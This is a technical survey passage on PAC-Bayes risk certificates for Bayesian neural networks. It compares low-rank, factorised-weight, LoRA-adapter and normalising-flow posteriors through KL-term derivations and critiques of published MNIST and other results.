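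## Low-rank posteriors

Kronecker posteriors correlate weights along the rows and columns of one layer at a time. A low-rank posterior replaces this fixed structure with a small number r of directions in weight space, which may involve weights from every layer.

The term "low-rank posterior" refers to two constructions. A *low-rank covariance* keeps a separate mean for every weight and puts the low-rank structure only in the noise. With *factorised weights*, each weight matrix is the product of two thin random matrices, so the matrix itself has low rank. A low-rank covariance works with the usual Gaussian prior, but the distribution of factorised weights has an infinite KL divergence from it.

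### A diagonal plus a few directions

Let D be a d × d diagonal matrix with positive entries and V a d × r matrix. Noise with covariance Σ = D + VVᵀ is easy to draw. Each weight gets independent Gaussian noise with variance given by its diagonal entry in D, and then the vector Vz is added to the weights, where z contains r further independent standard Gaussian numbers.

The KL term needs det Σ. Dividing each weight by √Dᵢᵢ turns Σ into I + XXᵀ, with X = D^(−1/2)V. The non-zero eigenvalues of XXᵀ are the same as those of the r × r matrix XᵀX, and this gives the matrix determinant lemma:

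$$\det(D+VV^\top)=\det(I_r+V^\top D^{-1}V)\prod_{i=1}^dD_{ii}.$$

Against the isotropic prior, the KL term is therefore

$$\frac12\left[\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2+\sum_iD_{ii}+\|V\|_F^2}{\sigma^2}-d-\sum_i\ln\frac{D_{ii}}{\sigma^2}-\ln\det(I_r+V^\top D^{-1}V)\right],$$

where ‖V‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of V. With r = 10, the only determinant left to compute is that of a 10 × 10 matrix, however large the network.

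In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) attribute a low-rank-plus-diagonal covariance to Tomczak, Swaroop and Turner (2020) and group the k-tied Normal with it. However, *The k-tied Normal Distribution* (2020) concerns a diagonal posterior. Only the matrix of standard deviations is low-rank, which saves parameters but adds no correlations between weights.

Mishkin, Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *SLANG*, gave the low-rank structure to the *inverse* covariance instead:

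$$\Sigma^{-1}=D+UU^\top.$$

The same lemma applies, with ln det Σ = −Σᵢ ln Dᵢᵢ − ln det(I_r + UᵀD⁻¹U). The trace also reduces to small matrices:

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma=\sum_i\frac1{D_{ii}}-\mathrm{tr}\big[(I_r+U^\top D^{-1}U)^{-1}U^\top D^{-2}U\big].$$

The two forms represent opposite kinds of correlation. The columns of V are directions in which the posterior has more noise than its diagonal part provides, and the columns of U are directions in which it has less.

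### Which form suits a PAC-Bayes bound

In the quadratic model, the best inverse covariance is nλH + I/σ². If H has only r non-zero eigenvalues, this is a diagonal matrix plus a rank-r matrix, so SLANG's form can represent the best posterior exactly. That posterior keeps the prior's variance except along the r eigenvectors of H with non-zero eigenvalues.

The covariance form does badly in the same situation. In the earlier example of one sharp direction spread evenly over 1,000 weights, the best diagonal posterior added 347 nats of training loss and KL, and the best full covariance added 3.5. SLANG's form matches that 3.5 with a single column. The posterior has to be narrow in one direction and wide in the other 999, but in the covariance form V can only add width to a diagonal that is already narrow. Using r columns reduces the diagonal posterior's 347 nats by at most (r/2) ln 2, so using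 ten leaves at least 343.

A covariance of the form D + VVᵀ suits a posterior that is narrow in all but a few directions, but a posterior that narrow would make the bound vacuous for most networks. A few columns of V would also not cover the flat directions created by rescaling ReLU neurons. There is one for each hidden neuron, so a layer of 600 neurons would need 600 columns to put extra noise along all of them.

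### How SLANG finds its directions

SLANG stands for "stochastic, low-rank, approximate natural-gradient". At each step the algorithm draws a weight vector from the current posterior and computes the gradient g of the log-likelihood for each example in a small batch. It then replaces the inverse covariance with a weighted average of its old value and a new estimate. The new estimate is the prior's inverse covariance plus the sum of the outer products ggᵀ, scaled up to the full dataset. This update raises the rank of the low-rank part, so the algorithm keeps only that part's r leading eigenvectors. It then corrects D so that the truncation leaves the diagonal of the inverse covariance unchanged.

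With this correction, the posterior changes from diagonal to full-covariance as r grows. At r = 0, each weight has variance 1/Λᵢᵢ, which gives the best diagonal posterior in the quadratic model, and at r = d the posterior has the full covariance. For values of r in between, the correction treats the missing directions as a diagonal posterior would, by reducing the variance of every weight they involve.

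Those missing directions can be expensive. Suppose that ten sharp directions, each with nλσ²h = 1,000, are all spread evenly over the same 1,000 weights. Keeping the diagonal exact, as SLANG does, gives these totals for extra training loss and KL:

| Directions stored | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 (diagonal) | 1,199 |
| 5 | 911 |
| 9 | 377 |
| 10 | 35 |

Storing five of the ten directions closes only a quarter of the gap, because the other five still require a narrow posterior on all 1,000 weights. Without the diagonal correction the result would be worse, because one missing direction would add about 500 nats of training loss.

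In practice, the eigenvalues decay rather than all being equal as in this example, so the leading directions should help more. But Mishkin and colleagues suggest values such as 5 or 10 for r, while Yang and colleagues counted 2,429 directions sharp enough to matter in an MNIST network. A rank of 5 or 10 would probably recover only part of what a diagonal posterior loses.

Published evidence supports the basic mechanism. Mishkin and colleagues compared SLANG and a diagonal posterior with a full Gaussian on USPS, another dataset of handwritten digits. The means agreed closely, but the diagonal posterior's variances were far too small, as the quadratic model predicts. SLANG avoided this problem, and its correlations became more accurate as r increased.

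Mishkin and colleagues developed SLANG to improve uncertainty estimates. It is unclear whether anyone has computed a PAC-Bayes certificate with either form, though nothing in the method prevents it. SLANG minimises the summed cross-entropy plus the KL term, which is the usual linear objective with λ = 1 and an unbounded loss. To compute a certificate, one would centre the prior at the random initialisation instead of zero, then evaluate the exact KL term and a bounded loss after training. One would also check the estimated curvature, which can be too low because SLANG computes its gradients from the true labels, as some versions of K-FAC do.

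### Weight matrices as random products

Factorised weights start from a different assumption, that a good network exists whose weight matrices have low rank. Toure and Stephens write each m × n weight matrix as

$$W=AB^\top,$$

where A is m × r and B is n × r. (These are not the square mixing matrices of the Kronecker posteriors.) The entries of A and B have independent Gaussian posteriors, so code for a diagonal posterior needs little change, and the product creates the correlations.

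Let aᵢₖ and αᵢₖ be the mean and variance of the entry Aᵢₖ, and let bⱼₖ and βⱼₖ be those of Bⱼₖ. The general formula of Toure and Stephens then reduces to three cases for two different weights:

- in the same row, Cov(Wᵢⱼ, Wᵢⱼ′) = Σₖ αᵢₖ bⱼₖ bⱼ′ₖ;
- in the same column, Cov(Wᵢⱼ, Wᵢ′ⱼ) = Σₖ aᵢₖ aᵢ′ₖ βⱼₖ;
- in different rows and different columns, the covariance is zero.

The last case limits what Toure and Stephens call global structure in weight space. Two weights in different rows and columns depend on separate entries of A and B, so they are independent. A Kronecker posterior can correlate such a pair. In the other two cases, correlation also requires non-zero means. If every mean bⱼₖ is zero, weights in the same row are uncorrelated, however noisy A is.

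Yet the weights as a whole are strongly dependent. When the rank r is 1, the four weights where any two rows and two columns meet satisfy W₁₁W₂₂ = W₁₂W₂₁, so three of them determine the fourth (unless one of them is zero). No covariance matrix can express this constraint, so a factorised posterior is not Gaussian, whatever its covariance.

### Why the KL term has to use the factors

The same constraint makes the usual KL term infinite. If an m × n weight matrix has rank at most r, with r smaller than both m and n, every (r + 1) × (r + 1) submatrix has determinant zero. Each determinant is a nonzero polynomial in the weights, so it vanishes only on a set of zero volume. The posterior therefore puts all its probability on a set of zero volume, which is what "singular" means in the title of Toure and Stephens's paper. A Gaussian prior on the full weights gives that set probability zero, so the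 KL divergence is infinite for the same reason as for a single weight vector.

The remedy is to put the prior on A and B as well. PAC-Bayes theorems hold for whatever random quantities define the predictor, so one can treat (A, B) as the parameters and use KL(Q_AB‖P_AB). For Gaussian factors and a Gaussian prior, this is the usual diagonal formula. Toure and Stephens chose a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian as the prior for each entry. The KL term then has no closed form, so they estimated it by sampling.

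How does this relate to the distribution of the weights themselves? Let Q_W and P_W be the distributions of ABᵀ under the posterior and the prior. The data-processing inequality states that applying the same operation to two random quantities cannot increase the KL divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_W\|P_W)\le\mathrm{KL}(Q_{AB}\|P_{AB}).$$

The inequality holds because, by the chain rule, the right-hand side equals the left-hand side plus the average KL divergence between the two conditional distributions of the factors given their product, which is never negative. Both Q_W and P_W are supported on the low-rank matrices, so the left-hand side can be finite. A certificate computed from the factors is therefore valid for the weights, but it may be looser than necessary.

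The excess comes from the many ways of factorising the same matrix. Reversing the sign of the same column in A and B leaves ABᵀ unchanged, as does reordering the columns of both in the same way. With r = 20, this gives 2²⁰·20! equivalent copies of every pair of factors. If the prior gives all copies equal density and the posterior concentrates on one, at least ln(2²⁰·20!), or 56 nats, of that layer's KL term only identifies the copy, which has no effect on the predictions. Continuous changes, such as doubling a column of A and halving the matching column of B, add further excess. Centring the prior at the random initial factors should remove much of this excess, as it does for ordinary weights.

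One can also choose the rank after looking at the data. A union bound over 20 candidate ranks, each with its own fixed prior, adds only ln 20, or about 3 nats.

### The bound of Toure and Stephens

Toure and Stephens argue that factorised weights have tighter PAC-Bayes bounds. They use McAllester's square-root bound and replace the KL term with an upper limit, the number of random parameters times the largest KL divergence of any one parameter, C_max. An ordinary layer has mn parameters and a factorised one has r(m + n). If C_max is the same for both, the ratio of the two complexity terms is

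$$\sqrt{\frac{r(m+n)}{mn}}.$$

For a layer with 1,200 inputs, 1,200 outputs and r = 25, the ratio is 0.20, apparently a fivefold improvement.

This comparison of two upper limits gives little information about the KL terms. In Dziugaite and Roy's network, most weights stayed so close to the prior that removing them would have barely reduced the KL. Each remaining parameter may add more to the KL, since an entry of A moves a whole row of weights at once and the data are likely to constrain it more tightly than a single weight. In the example with 1,200 inputs, the advantage disappears if the average KL per parameter rises by a factor of 24.

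Toure and Stephens recognise that C_max may differ between the two models, but expect it to be similar when both use the same kind of distribution. Even then, either model could have the larger actual KL term, because the KL terms depend on the average parameter, not the worst one.

They also plotted a numerical bound for an LSTM that forecasts air pollution in Beijing. The bound rises with the rank and becomes vacuous, passing 1, at a rank of about 11. But the model whose forecasting results they report uses ranks 14 and 20, which are both above that. At rank 14, factorising the first layer's 15 × 256 input matrix also barely reduces the number of entries, from 3,840 to 3,794.

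The plot is hard to interpret further because Toure and Stephens do not report how they scaled the loss, how they obtained the KL term, or whether they trained a separate model at each rank. The theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, whereas the LSTM predicts a continuous quantity. It also requires independent examples, but the examples here are sliding 24-hour windows, and consecutive windows share 23 hours of data. For these reasons the numbers are not risk certificates, even at the lowest ranks.

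The training objective may explain why the bound is so large. It weighted the KL term by 0.09/n, compared with 1/n in an ordinary Bayesian objective, so it penalised a large KL divergence only weakly. Toure and Stephens also centred the prior at zero instead of at the initialisation.

Toure and Stephens conclude from the plot that full-rank Bayesian models have vacuous bounds "regardless of configuration". Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16.1% is a counterexample, for a network with more than eight weights per training example. The unfactorised LSTM has about 53,000 weights in its recurrent layers and 29,213 training examples, which is fewer than two weights per example. If training could reduce its KL term to a hundredth of a nat per weight, as in Dziugaite and Roy's network, the complexity term would be about 0.10.

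A second bound in the paper uses Gaussian complexity, which measures how well a class of networks can fit random noise. Unlike the PAC-Bayes bound, it applies to the average prediction over the posterior. The bound falls from 45.56 at full rank to 18.97 at low rank, but both values are vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1.

### What the rank restriction costs in accuracy

A smaller KL term is worth having only if the low-rank network still fits the data. Toure and Stephens bound the loss of accuracy through the singular values of a trained full-rank matrix W*, which measure its strength along successive pairs of input and output patterns. If the loss changes by at most K per unit change in the output, and no input vector is longer than R, cutting W* down to its best rank-r approximation changes the expected loss by at most

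$$KR\sqrt{\sum_{i>r}s_i^2},$$

where sᵢ are the singular values in decreasing order. The bound treats the network as a single linear layer, and it is useful only if the singular values fall quickly. In their hospital-mortality network, 15 directions held about 74% of the sum of squares in each of the two hidden layers' matrices. The discarded part then has about half the norm of the whole matrix, so the formula allows a large change.

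Measured accuracy is more encouraging. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units scored 98.15% with a diagonal posterior on the full weights and 97.32% with factorised weights of rank 25. On Fashion-MNIST the scores were 89.21% and 88.69%. These figures come from averaging 50 predictions, so they do not give the randomised predictor's error, but they suggest that factorisation lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. At the earlier worked example's rate of about 900 nats per point, factorisation would have to reduce the KL term by roughly 750 nats to offset the drop on MNIST. Toure and Stephens do not report the KL terms, so these experiments do not show whether it does.

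### Posteriors over language-model adapters

Low-rank factors are standard in fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pre-trained weight matrix and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 8, the two factors have 65,536 entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

Low-rank fine-tuning of a pre-trained model suits a PAC-Bayes bound well. The frozen weights are the same under the prior and the posterior, so only the low-rank factors contribute to the KL term. One factor usually starts at zero, so a prior centred at the starting point is centred on the pre-trained model. The bound is valid only if the pre-training data did not include the examples used to compute it, which is hard to guarantee for a public benchmark.

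Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) proposed one of the more flexible posteriors of this kind in *Bayesian-LoRA*, which shares its name with an earlier method by Meo and colleagues. Each factor depends on a much smaller random matrix U. A normalising flow turns simple noise into U, two fixed-size matrices project U up to the shape of the factor, and Gaussian noise is added to the result. The posterior uses the same Gaussian noise as the prior, except that its standard deviation is multiplied by a trainable scale s.

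By the chain rule, the KL term has two parts, one for the small matrices and one for the added noise:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_U\|P_U)+\frac N2\,(s^2-1-2\ln s),$$

where N is the number of entries in all the factors. The flow affects only the first part. The second can easily dominate, since every entry pays for the same scale. For the 65,536 entries above, s = 0.9 adds about 680 nats and s = 0.5 adds about 20,900, and a language model has many such matrices. Fixing s = 1 would remove the second part altogether, if the model can tolerate that much noise.

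Lin and colleagues designed Bayesian-LoRA to improve calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and report that it reduces calibration error by up to 84% on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. It does not provide a risk certificate. Its KL term cannot be used in a PAC-Bayes bound as it stands, because training also adjusts the covariance of the prior. A certificate would require fixing that covariance and the projection matrices in advance, or learning them from separate data.

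Other adapter posteriors differ in whether a PAC-Bayes bound could certify them. Toure and Stephens describe a method that uses K-FAC to fit a Gaussian to the factors. This Gaussian has a finite KL divergence from a fixed Gaussian prior. They also describe Bella, which represents the posterior by a finite set of adapters. Such a set, like a single weight vector, has infinite KL divergence from any prior with a density, so a bound would need added noise or a discrete prior.

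A simpler option is to freeze one factor at its random initial value and train only the other. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that this hardly affects performance. With one factor frozen, the weight update is linear in the trainable factor, so a Gaussian on that factor gives Gaussian weights with correlations along rows or columns. If the frozen factor has full rank, each update corresponds to exactly one value of the trainable factor, which removes the excess KL from equivalent factorisations.

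Kratsios and colleagues prove a bound for this set-up that holds for every value of the trained factor and uses no prior or posterior. Its main term grows with the square root of the ratio of trainable entries to examples. With the constants included and the logarithmic factor set to 1, training 32,768 entries would require about 19 million examples to bring the bound below 1. A PAC-Bayes bound could be much smaller, since it depends on how far the entries move from the prior and how much noise they tolerate. Kratsios and colleagues also list earlier PAC-Bayes guarantees for LoRA, including work by Lotfi and colleagues. Those bounds, for language models, rely on compressing the adapter instead of learning a noise distribution for it.

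## Normalising-flow posteriors

When the training loss is exactly quadratic, no posterior can beat the best Gaussian. Real losses are not quadratic, so the Gibbs posterior can be bent or lopsided in ways a covariance matrix can't describe. A normalising flow can represent such shapes. It is an invertible map that turns simple noise into a complex distribution with a computable density. Rezende and Mohamed proposed flows for variational inference in 2015, and Huang and colleagues first used them to tighten a PAC-Bayes bound.

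### One map for samples and density

Let ε be a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and let w = g(ε) for an invertible map g. The Jacobian J(ε) is the matrix of partial derivatives of g, and |det J(ε)| is the factor by which g stretches volume near ε. Stretching spreads the same probability over more space, so the density of w is

$$q(w)=\frac{q_0(\varepsilon)}{|\det J(\varepsilon)|},$$

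where q₀ is the density of the Gaussian noise. To draw a weight vector, one applies g to fresh noise. The density at that weight vector then requires no inversion of g, because one already has the noise that produced it. Most flows chain several simple maps, and the log-determinants of the maps add up.

Against the isotropic prior, the KL term becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac12\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}\|w-w_0\|^2}{\sigma^2}-d+d\ln\sigma^2\right]-\mathbb{E}\ln|\det J(\varepsilon)|.$$

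If g is linear, the last term is ½ ln det Σ and the formula reduces to the full-covariance one. For other maps, the averages rarely have a closed form, so we estimate them from samples.

The formula also shows what a non-Gaussian shape costs. Let G be the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as Q. Since the logarithm of the ratio of two Gaussian densities is quadratic, it has the same average under Q as under G, and therefore

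$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathrm{KL}(G\|P)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|G).$$

For a given mean and covariance, a non-Gaussian posterior has a larger KL term than a Gaussian one, just as correlation increases the KL term for given variances. A flow can tighten the bound only if its shape lowers the training error or allows wider noise.

### Curved valleys, skew and several modes

Neural networks often have curved valleys in their loss. For example, if a ReLU neuron has one positive incoming weight a, one outgoing weight b and no bias, rescaling the weights while keeping ab constant doesn't change the loss, so equally good settings lie along a hyperbola. A Gaussian can line up with the hyperbola's tangent at one point, but samples far along the tangent fall outside the valley.

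A parabola makes the arithmetic easier. Measure two weights from the prior's centre in units of its standard deviation, and suppose that nλ times the training loss is 50(u₂ − u₁²/2)². The following flow stays close to the valley floor:

$$u_1=0.74\,\varepsilon_1,\qquad u_2=\tfrac12u_1^2+0.1\,\varepsilon_2.$$

| Posterior | Loss term (nats) | KL term (nats) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Gaussian, any covariance | 0.72 | 2.54 | 3.26 |
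| Curved flow | 0.50 | 1.99 | 2.49 |

The best Gaussian keeps 9% of the prior's variance in u₁, while the flow keeps 55%. The Gaussian has to be narrow because wider noise would reach the valley's sides, where the loss is higher. The flow first rescales the noise, then shifts u₂ by a function of u₁. This shift moves each vertical strip of the plane up or down without stretching it, so its Jacobian determinant is 1.

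A flow can also represent skew. If the loss rises steeply on one side of the trained weights and gently on the other, the noise can extend further on the gentle side.

Several separate modes are harder for a flow to represent, because a continuous map cannot split the noise into disconnected pieces. Some probability always remains between the modes, and making it small requires a very steep map. The benefit is also small, since covering M equally good regions instead of one lowers the KL term by at most ln M, which is 0.7 nats for two regions and 6.9 for a thousand. To gain thousands of nats, a posterior would have to cover something like all 600! orderings of 600 hidden units, for which ln M is 3,242. No practical flow could do this, and a prior centred at the random initialisation already favours one ordering.

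### Why one flow over all the weights is impractical

A fully connected MNIST network with one hidden layer of 600 units has 477,010 weights and biases. The Jacobian of a general map on these parameters has about 228 billion entries, and computing its determinant would take on the order of 10¹⁷ operations for each draw.

Some maps have determinants that are easy to compute, but they have other limits. A planar map adds a·tanh(bᵀw + c) to the weight vector w, where a and b are vectors of the same length as w. Its determinant is a single short expression, but the map bends the distribution along only one direction. Each planar step also needs two extra matrices the size of the weight matrix, as Louizos and Welling (2017) point out in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*. A map that shifts half of the weights by a function of the other half can be much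 more flexible, but even a dense linear function from one half to the other would have 57 billion parameters.

Louizos and Welling's second objection is that a flow over the weights prevents one from drawing the noise directly in a layer's outputs. With independent Gaussian weights, the outputs for a given input are also independent Gaussians, so one can draw their noise separately for each training example, which makes the gradients less noisy.

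Pitas considered flows for his risk-complexity plots but decided against them because they are unstable to train and need careful tuning, and each plot needed about a hundred classifiers. Each classifier also needed 10,000 to 100,000 posterior samples to estimate its training error rigorously, and every map in a flow adds to the time per sample.

### The Kronecker flow

Huang and colleagues made flows manageable by extending the matrix-normal posterior, in which A applies one linear map to every column of the noise and B applies another to every row. The Kronecker flow replaces both with nonlinear maps:

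1. Fill a matrix E, with one row per neuron and one column per input, with independent standard Gaussian noise.
2. Apply an invertible map g_A to every column.
3. Apply an invertible map g_B to every row of the result.

The maps can absorb the mean and scale of each weight.

The determinant is cheap because g_A treats the columns separately. With the entries of E listed column by column, the Jacobian of step 2 is block-diagonal, with one block for each column and zeros everywhere else. Listing them row by row does the same for step 3. The log-determinant is therefore a sum over blocks,

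$$\ln|\det J|=\sum_{j}\ln|\det J_A(\text{column }j)|+\sum_{i}\ln|\det J_B(\text{row }i)|.$$

For a layer with 784 inputs and 600 neurons, this means 784 blocks of size 600 × 600 and 600 blocks of size 784 × 784, instead of one matrix with 470,400 rows.

Even these determinants disappear with volume-preserving maps. A coupling map splits a vector into two parts and computes

$$(x_a,\,x_b)\;\mapsto\;(x_a,\;x_b+t(x_a)),$$

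where t can be any neural network. To invert the map, one subtracts t(x_a) again, so t itself need not be invertible. An autoregressive map adds to each entry a function of all the entries before it. In both cases the Jacobian is triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is 1. The log-determinant then comes only from the scales of the individual weights and is a plain sum.

Huang and colleagues used autoregressive maps for their PAC-Bayes bounds on MNIST. They also tried a more flexible autoregressive flow, which performed about as well but was much slower to sample from.

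The construction has three weaknesses. First, every column passes through the same function, and so does every row. Huang and colleagues tried giving each row and column its own variant through a learned vector, but found this harder to optimise. Second, autoregressive maps create what they call "blind spots", because the weight in row i and column j depends only on noise from rows up to i and columns up to j. Two weights such as (1, 2) and (2, 1) can then be related only through the noise entry (1, 1), even though the numbering of neurons and inputs is arbitrary. Third, each layer still has its own noise, as in the matrix-normal posterior, so the flow cannot match the hyperbola in the ReLU example.

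### The MNIST certificates

The experiments followed Dziugaite and Roy's procedure on ten-class MNIST, using LeNet-5 and fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 600 units. Each posterior trained for 300 passes over the data, and the fully connected networks had no ordinary training beforehand. The certificates hold with probability at least 96.5%.

Huang and colleagues trained with two objectives. Their "Pinsker bound" is the classic square-root form, and their "Catoni bound" is the λ bound with λ = 1/β, except for its confidence term. They reported the inverted kl bound in every case. "Linear" stands for the repaired Kronecker form with triangular mixing matrices.

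| Network | Objective | Posterior | Training error | Test error | KL term (nats) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer | Catoni | Diagonal | 8.04% | 7.78% | 5,001 | 24.11% |
| 1 hidden layer | Catoni | Linear | 8.10% | 7.98% | 4,334 | 22.88% |
| 1 hidden layer | Catoni | Flow | 5.96% | 5.83% | 4,725 | 20.41% |
| 1 hidden layer | Pinsker | Diagonal | 6.62% | 6.66% | 5,968 | 23.77% |
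| 1 hidden layer | Pinsker | Linear | 6.09% | 5.98% | 5,292 | 21.69% |
| 2 hidden layers | Catoni | Diagonal | 7.66% | 7.70% | 6,555 | 26.41% |
| 2 hidden layers | Catoni | Linear | 8.33% | 8.26% | 5,996 | 26.43% |
| 2 hidden layers | Catoni | Flow | 5.90% | 5.76% | 5,921 | 22.53% |
| 2 hidden layers | Pinsker | Diagonal | 6.00% | 6.12% | 7,829 | 25.94% |
| 2 hidden layers | Pinsker | Linear | 5.90% | 5.96% | 7,554 | 25.33% |
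| LeNet-5 | Catoni | Diagonal | 2.12% | 2.31% | 3,177 | 10.83% |
| LeNet-5 | Catoni | Diagonal Kronecker | 2.95% | 2.87% | 3,477 | 12.96% |
| LeNet-5 | Catoni | Linear | 2.00% | 1.91% | 2,913 | 10.09% |
| LeNet-5 | Catoni | Flow | 2.01% | 2.14% | 2,873 | 10.03% |

With one hidden layer and the Catoni objective, adding linear correlations to the diagonal posterior reduced the KL term by 667 nats and left the training error unchanged. Replacing the linear correlations with the flow raised the KL term by 391 nats but lowered the training error by 2.1 percentage points. The flow's certificate is 3.7 points better than the diagonal posterior's, with about 3.2 points coming from the lower training error and 0.5 from the lower KL term.

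With two hidden layers, linear correlations seem to give no benefit, since the certificate stays at 26.4%. This is because the posterior was trained on a λ-type bound, while the reported certificate is a kl bound. Adding linear correlations raises the training error by 0.67 points and lowers the KL term by 559 nats, which reduces the λ bound from 35.6% to 34.7% but leaves the kl bound unchanged.

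This happens because the λ bound gives training error less weight relative to KL than the kl certificate does. At the diagonal posterior's figures for one hidden layer, one percentage point of training error changes the kl certificate as much as about 770 nats of KL do, but changes the λ bound only as much as about 440 nats do. Training on the λ bound therefore leaves too much training error. The surrogate loss has a similar effect. Huang and colleagues trained on cross-entropy divided by ln 10, which is not an upper bound on classification error for ten classes, although they describe it as one. A misclassified image counts as an error of 1 but can have a cross-entropy barely above ln 2, which becomes 0.30 after scaling. The certificates remain valid because they use the classification error itself, but the smaller loss gives accuracy less weight during training.

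The square-root objective gave every Gaussian posterior for the fully connected networks a better certificate, so the fairest comparison is between the flow and the best Gaussian under either objective. The flow's advantage over the best linear posterior then shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.3 with one hidden layer, and from 3.9 to 2.8 with two. With two hidden layers, the source of the gain also changes. The flow and the square-root-trained linear posterior have the same training error, 5.90%, so the gain comes from the flow's KL term, which is 1,633 nats lower.

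Huang and colleagues did not train the flow on the square-root objective because the flow's KL term has no closed form. Sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the term, but the square root of that estimate is biased. The linear objective avoids this bias because it does not take the square root. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks* (2025) minimises the inverted kl bound directly by differentiating the equation that defines it, which removes the mismatch between the training objective and the bound for Gaussians. A flow could use the same gradient with an estimated KL term, with some bias, and might then improve on 20.41%.

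For LeNet-5, linear correlations accounted for 0.74 of the total gain of 0.80 points. The remaining 0.06 is too small to mean much without error bars, which the table lacks. Unlike the other networks, LeNet-5 has convolutional layers, and Huang and colleagues averaged its parameters over recent training steps, which reduces noise in the final solution. The flow's larger gains on the fully connected networks could therefore reflect either curved dependence between weights or Gaussian baselines that were not fully optimised. Comparing the baselines with variances calculated from the curvature would help to distinguish these explanations, but the experiments don't include this comparison. The flow's certificate must also account for estimating its KL term from samples, which the next section covers.

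Accuracy results from ordinary Bayesian training are also mixed. For VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, Huang and colleagues report CIFAR-10 test errors of 17.7% with the diagonal posterior and 14.7% with both the linear posterior and the flow. With augmented training images, the errors were 10.7% for the diagonal posterior, 11.4% for the linear one and 9.9% for the flow.

### Multiplicative flows

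Louizos and Welling avoided a flow over the weights altogether. Their posterior gives each input of a fully connected layer a random scaling variable z_j, and the weights are independent Gaussians once the scaling variables are fixed:

$$W_{ij}\mid z\;\sim\;\mathcal N(z_jM_{ij},\,s_{ij}).$$

The flow generates only the vector z. For the layer with 784 inputs and 600 neurons, the flow acts on 784 numbers instead of 470,400, and the shortcut of drawing noise in the outputs still works. A convolutional layer has one scaling variable per filter.

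The scaling variables make the weights dependent. For two different weights,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij},W_{kl})=M_{ij}M_{kl}\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_j,z_l).$$

This covariance is a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank at most 784, whose directions depend on the mean weights. It can therefore only add width, a drawback it shares with the low-rank form D + VVᵀ. This remains true even if the flow gives z a skewed or many-peaked distribution. Flexibility that only adds width is probably the wrong kind for a PAC-Bayes bound.

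The KL term is also harder to compute than for a Kronecker flow. The density of W is an average over all values of z that could have produced it, and this integral has no closed form. Louizos and Welling introduced an auxiliary distribution r(z|W), which guesses z from the weights. In the notation used here, the resulting bound is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_W\|P_W)\le\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_{W|z}\|P_W)+\ln q(z)-\ln r(z|W)\big].$$

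By the chain rule, the right-hand side exceeds the left by the average KL divergence between the true distribution of z given W and the guess r. Overestimating the KL term loosens a certificate but keeps it valid. The inequality holds for every r, so one can train r on the same data as the posterior without invalidating the bound. Louizos and Welling used a second flow for r to keep the excess small.

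Louizos and Welling (2017) designed multiplicative normalising flows for accuracy and calibrated uncertainty, and computed no PAC-Bayes certificates. On MNIST, LeNet had a test error of 0.7% with the multiplicative flow and 0.9% with a diagonal posterior. On the first five classes of CIFAR-10, the errors were 16% with the flow and 22% with the diagonal posterior.

Louizos and Welling's method would need several changes to give a certificate. They centred the prior at zero with unit variance and initialised the weights' noise with a variance of about e⁻⁹. The gap between these variances alone adds 4 nats per weight to the KL term, some 400 times the final KL per weight in Dziugaite and Roy's network, although training can reduce it. They also capped the noise's standard deviation when computing predictions, at 0.5 on MNIST, but not in the KL term, whereas a certificate requires the training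 error and the KL term to be computed for the same posterior.

Krueger and colleagues went further in 2017 and put noise only on the scale and shift of each unit's input. This posterior has few enough dimensions for an ordinary flow but, as with last-layer noise, the prior would have to fix all the remaining weights.

### Flow and implicit posteriors since 2023

Few PAC-Bayes papers since 2023 have used a flow as the posterior, and the clearest example comes from control engineering. Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, trained neural controllers to steer two robots through a narrow passage without collisions. The controllers had about 900 parameters, few enough to fit a flow over all of them. The flow applied 16 planar maps to Gaussian noise to approximate the Gibbs posterior.

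They compared the flow with Stein variational gradient descent, which moves a small set of parameter vectors, called particles, towards the Gibbs posterior. With 32 recorded disturbances and one of two controller architectures, ordinary training gave a test cost of 0.092 on a scale from 0 to 1. The flow gave 0.074 and five particles gave 0.073, but the particles took three times as long to train. Like any finite set of weight vectors, the particles cannot have a certificate under a Gaussian prior.

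The published bounds are not quite certificates for the flow either. Boroujeni and colleagues calculated them for the exact Gibbs posterior but drew the controllers from the flow that approximates it. They could have avoided the mismatch, because their starting point is a bound for a single controller θ drawn from any posterior. For a cost between 0 and 1 and a λ fixed in advance, which here multiplies the whole training cost rather than the cost per example,

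$$L(\theta)\le\hat L(\theta)+\frac1\lambda\left[\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}+\ln\frac1\delta\right]+\frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

A flow gives q(θ) exactly for every controller it produces, so this bound needs no estimate of a KL term. It would have been looser on average than the bound for the Gibbs posterior, but it would have applied to the tested controllers. With the data-free prior, even the bounds for the Gibbs posterior exceeded 1 for up to 128 disturbances. Only a prior learned from part of the data brought them below 1.

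An implicit posterior can produce samples but gives no density for them. The main examples in recent PAC-Bayes work are the simulated Gibbs posteriors of Ujváry and colleagues and of Maurer and colleagues. No PAC-Bayes bound based on a diffusion model over network weights seems to have appeared. *PAC-DP* (2026) uses a diffusion model as the predictor, a robot policy, and the posterior over its weights uses the usual reparameterised noise. The recent theory described in earlier sections concerns Gibbs posteriors and Gaussians, not flows.

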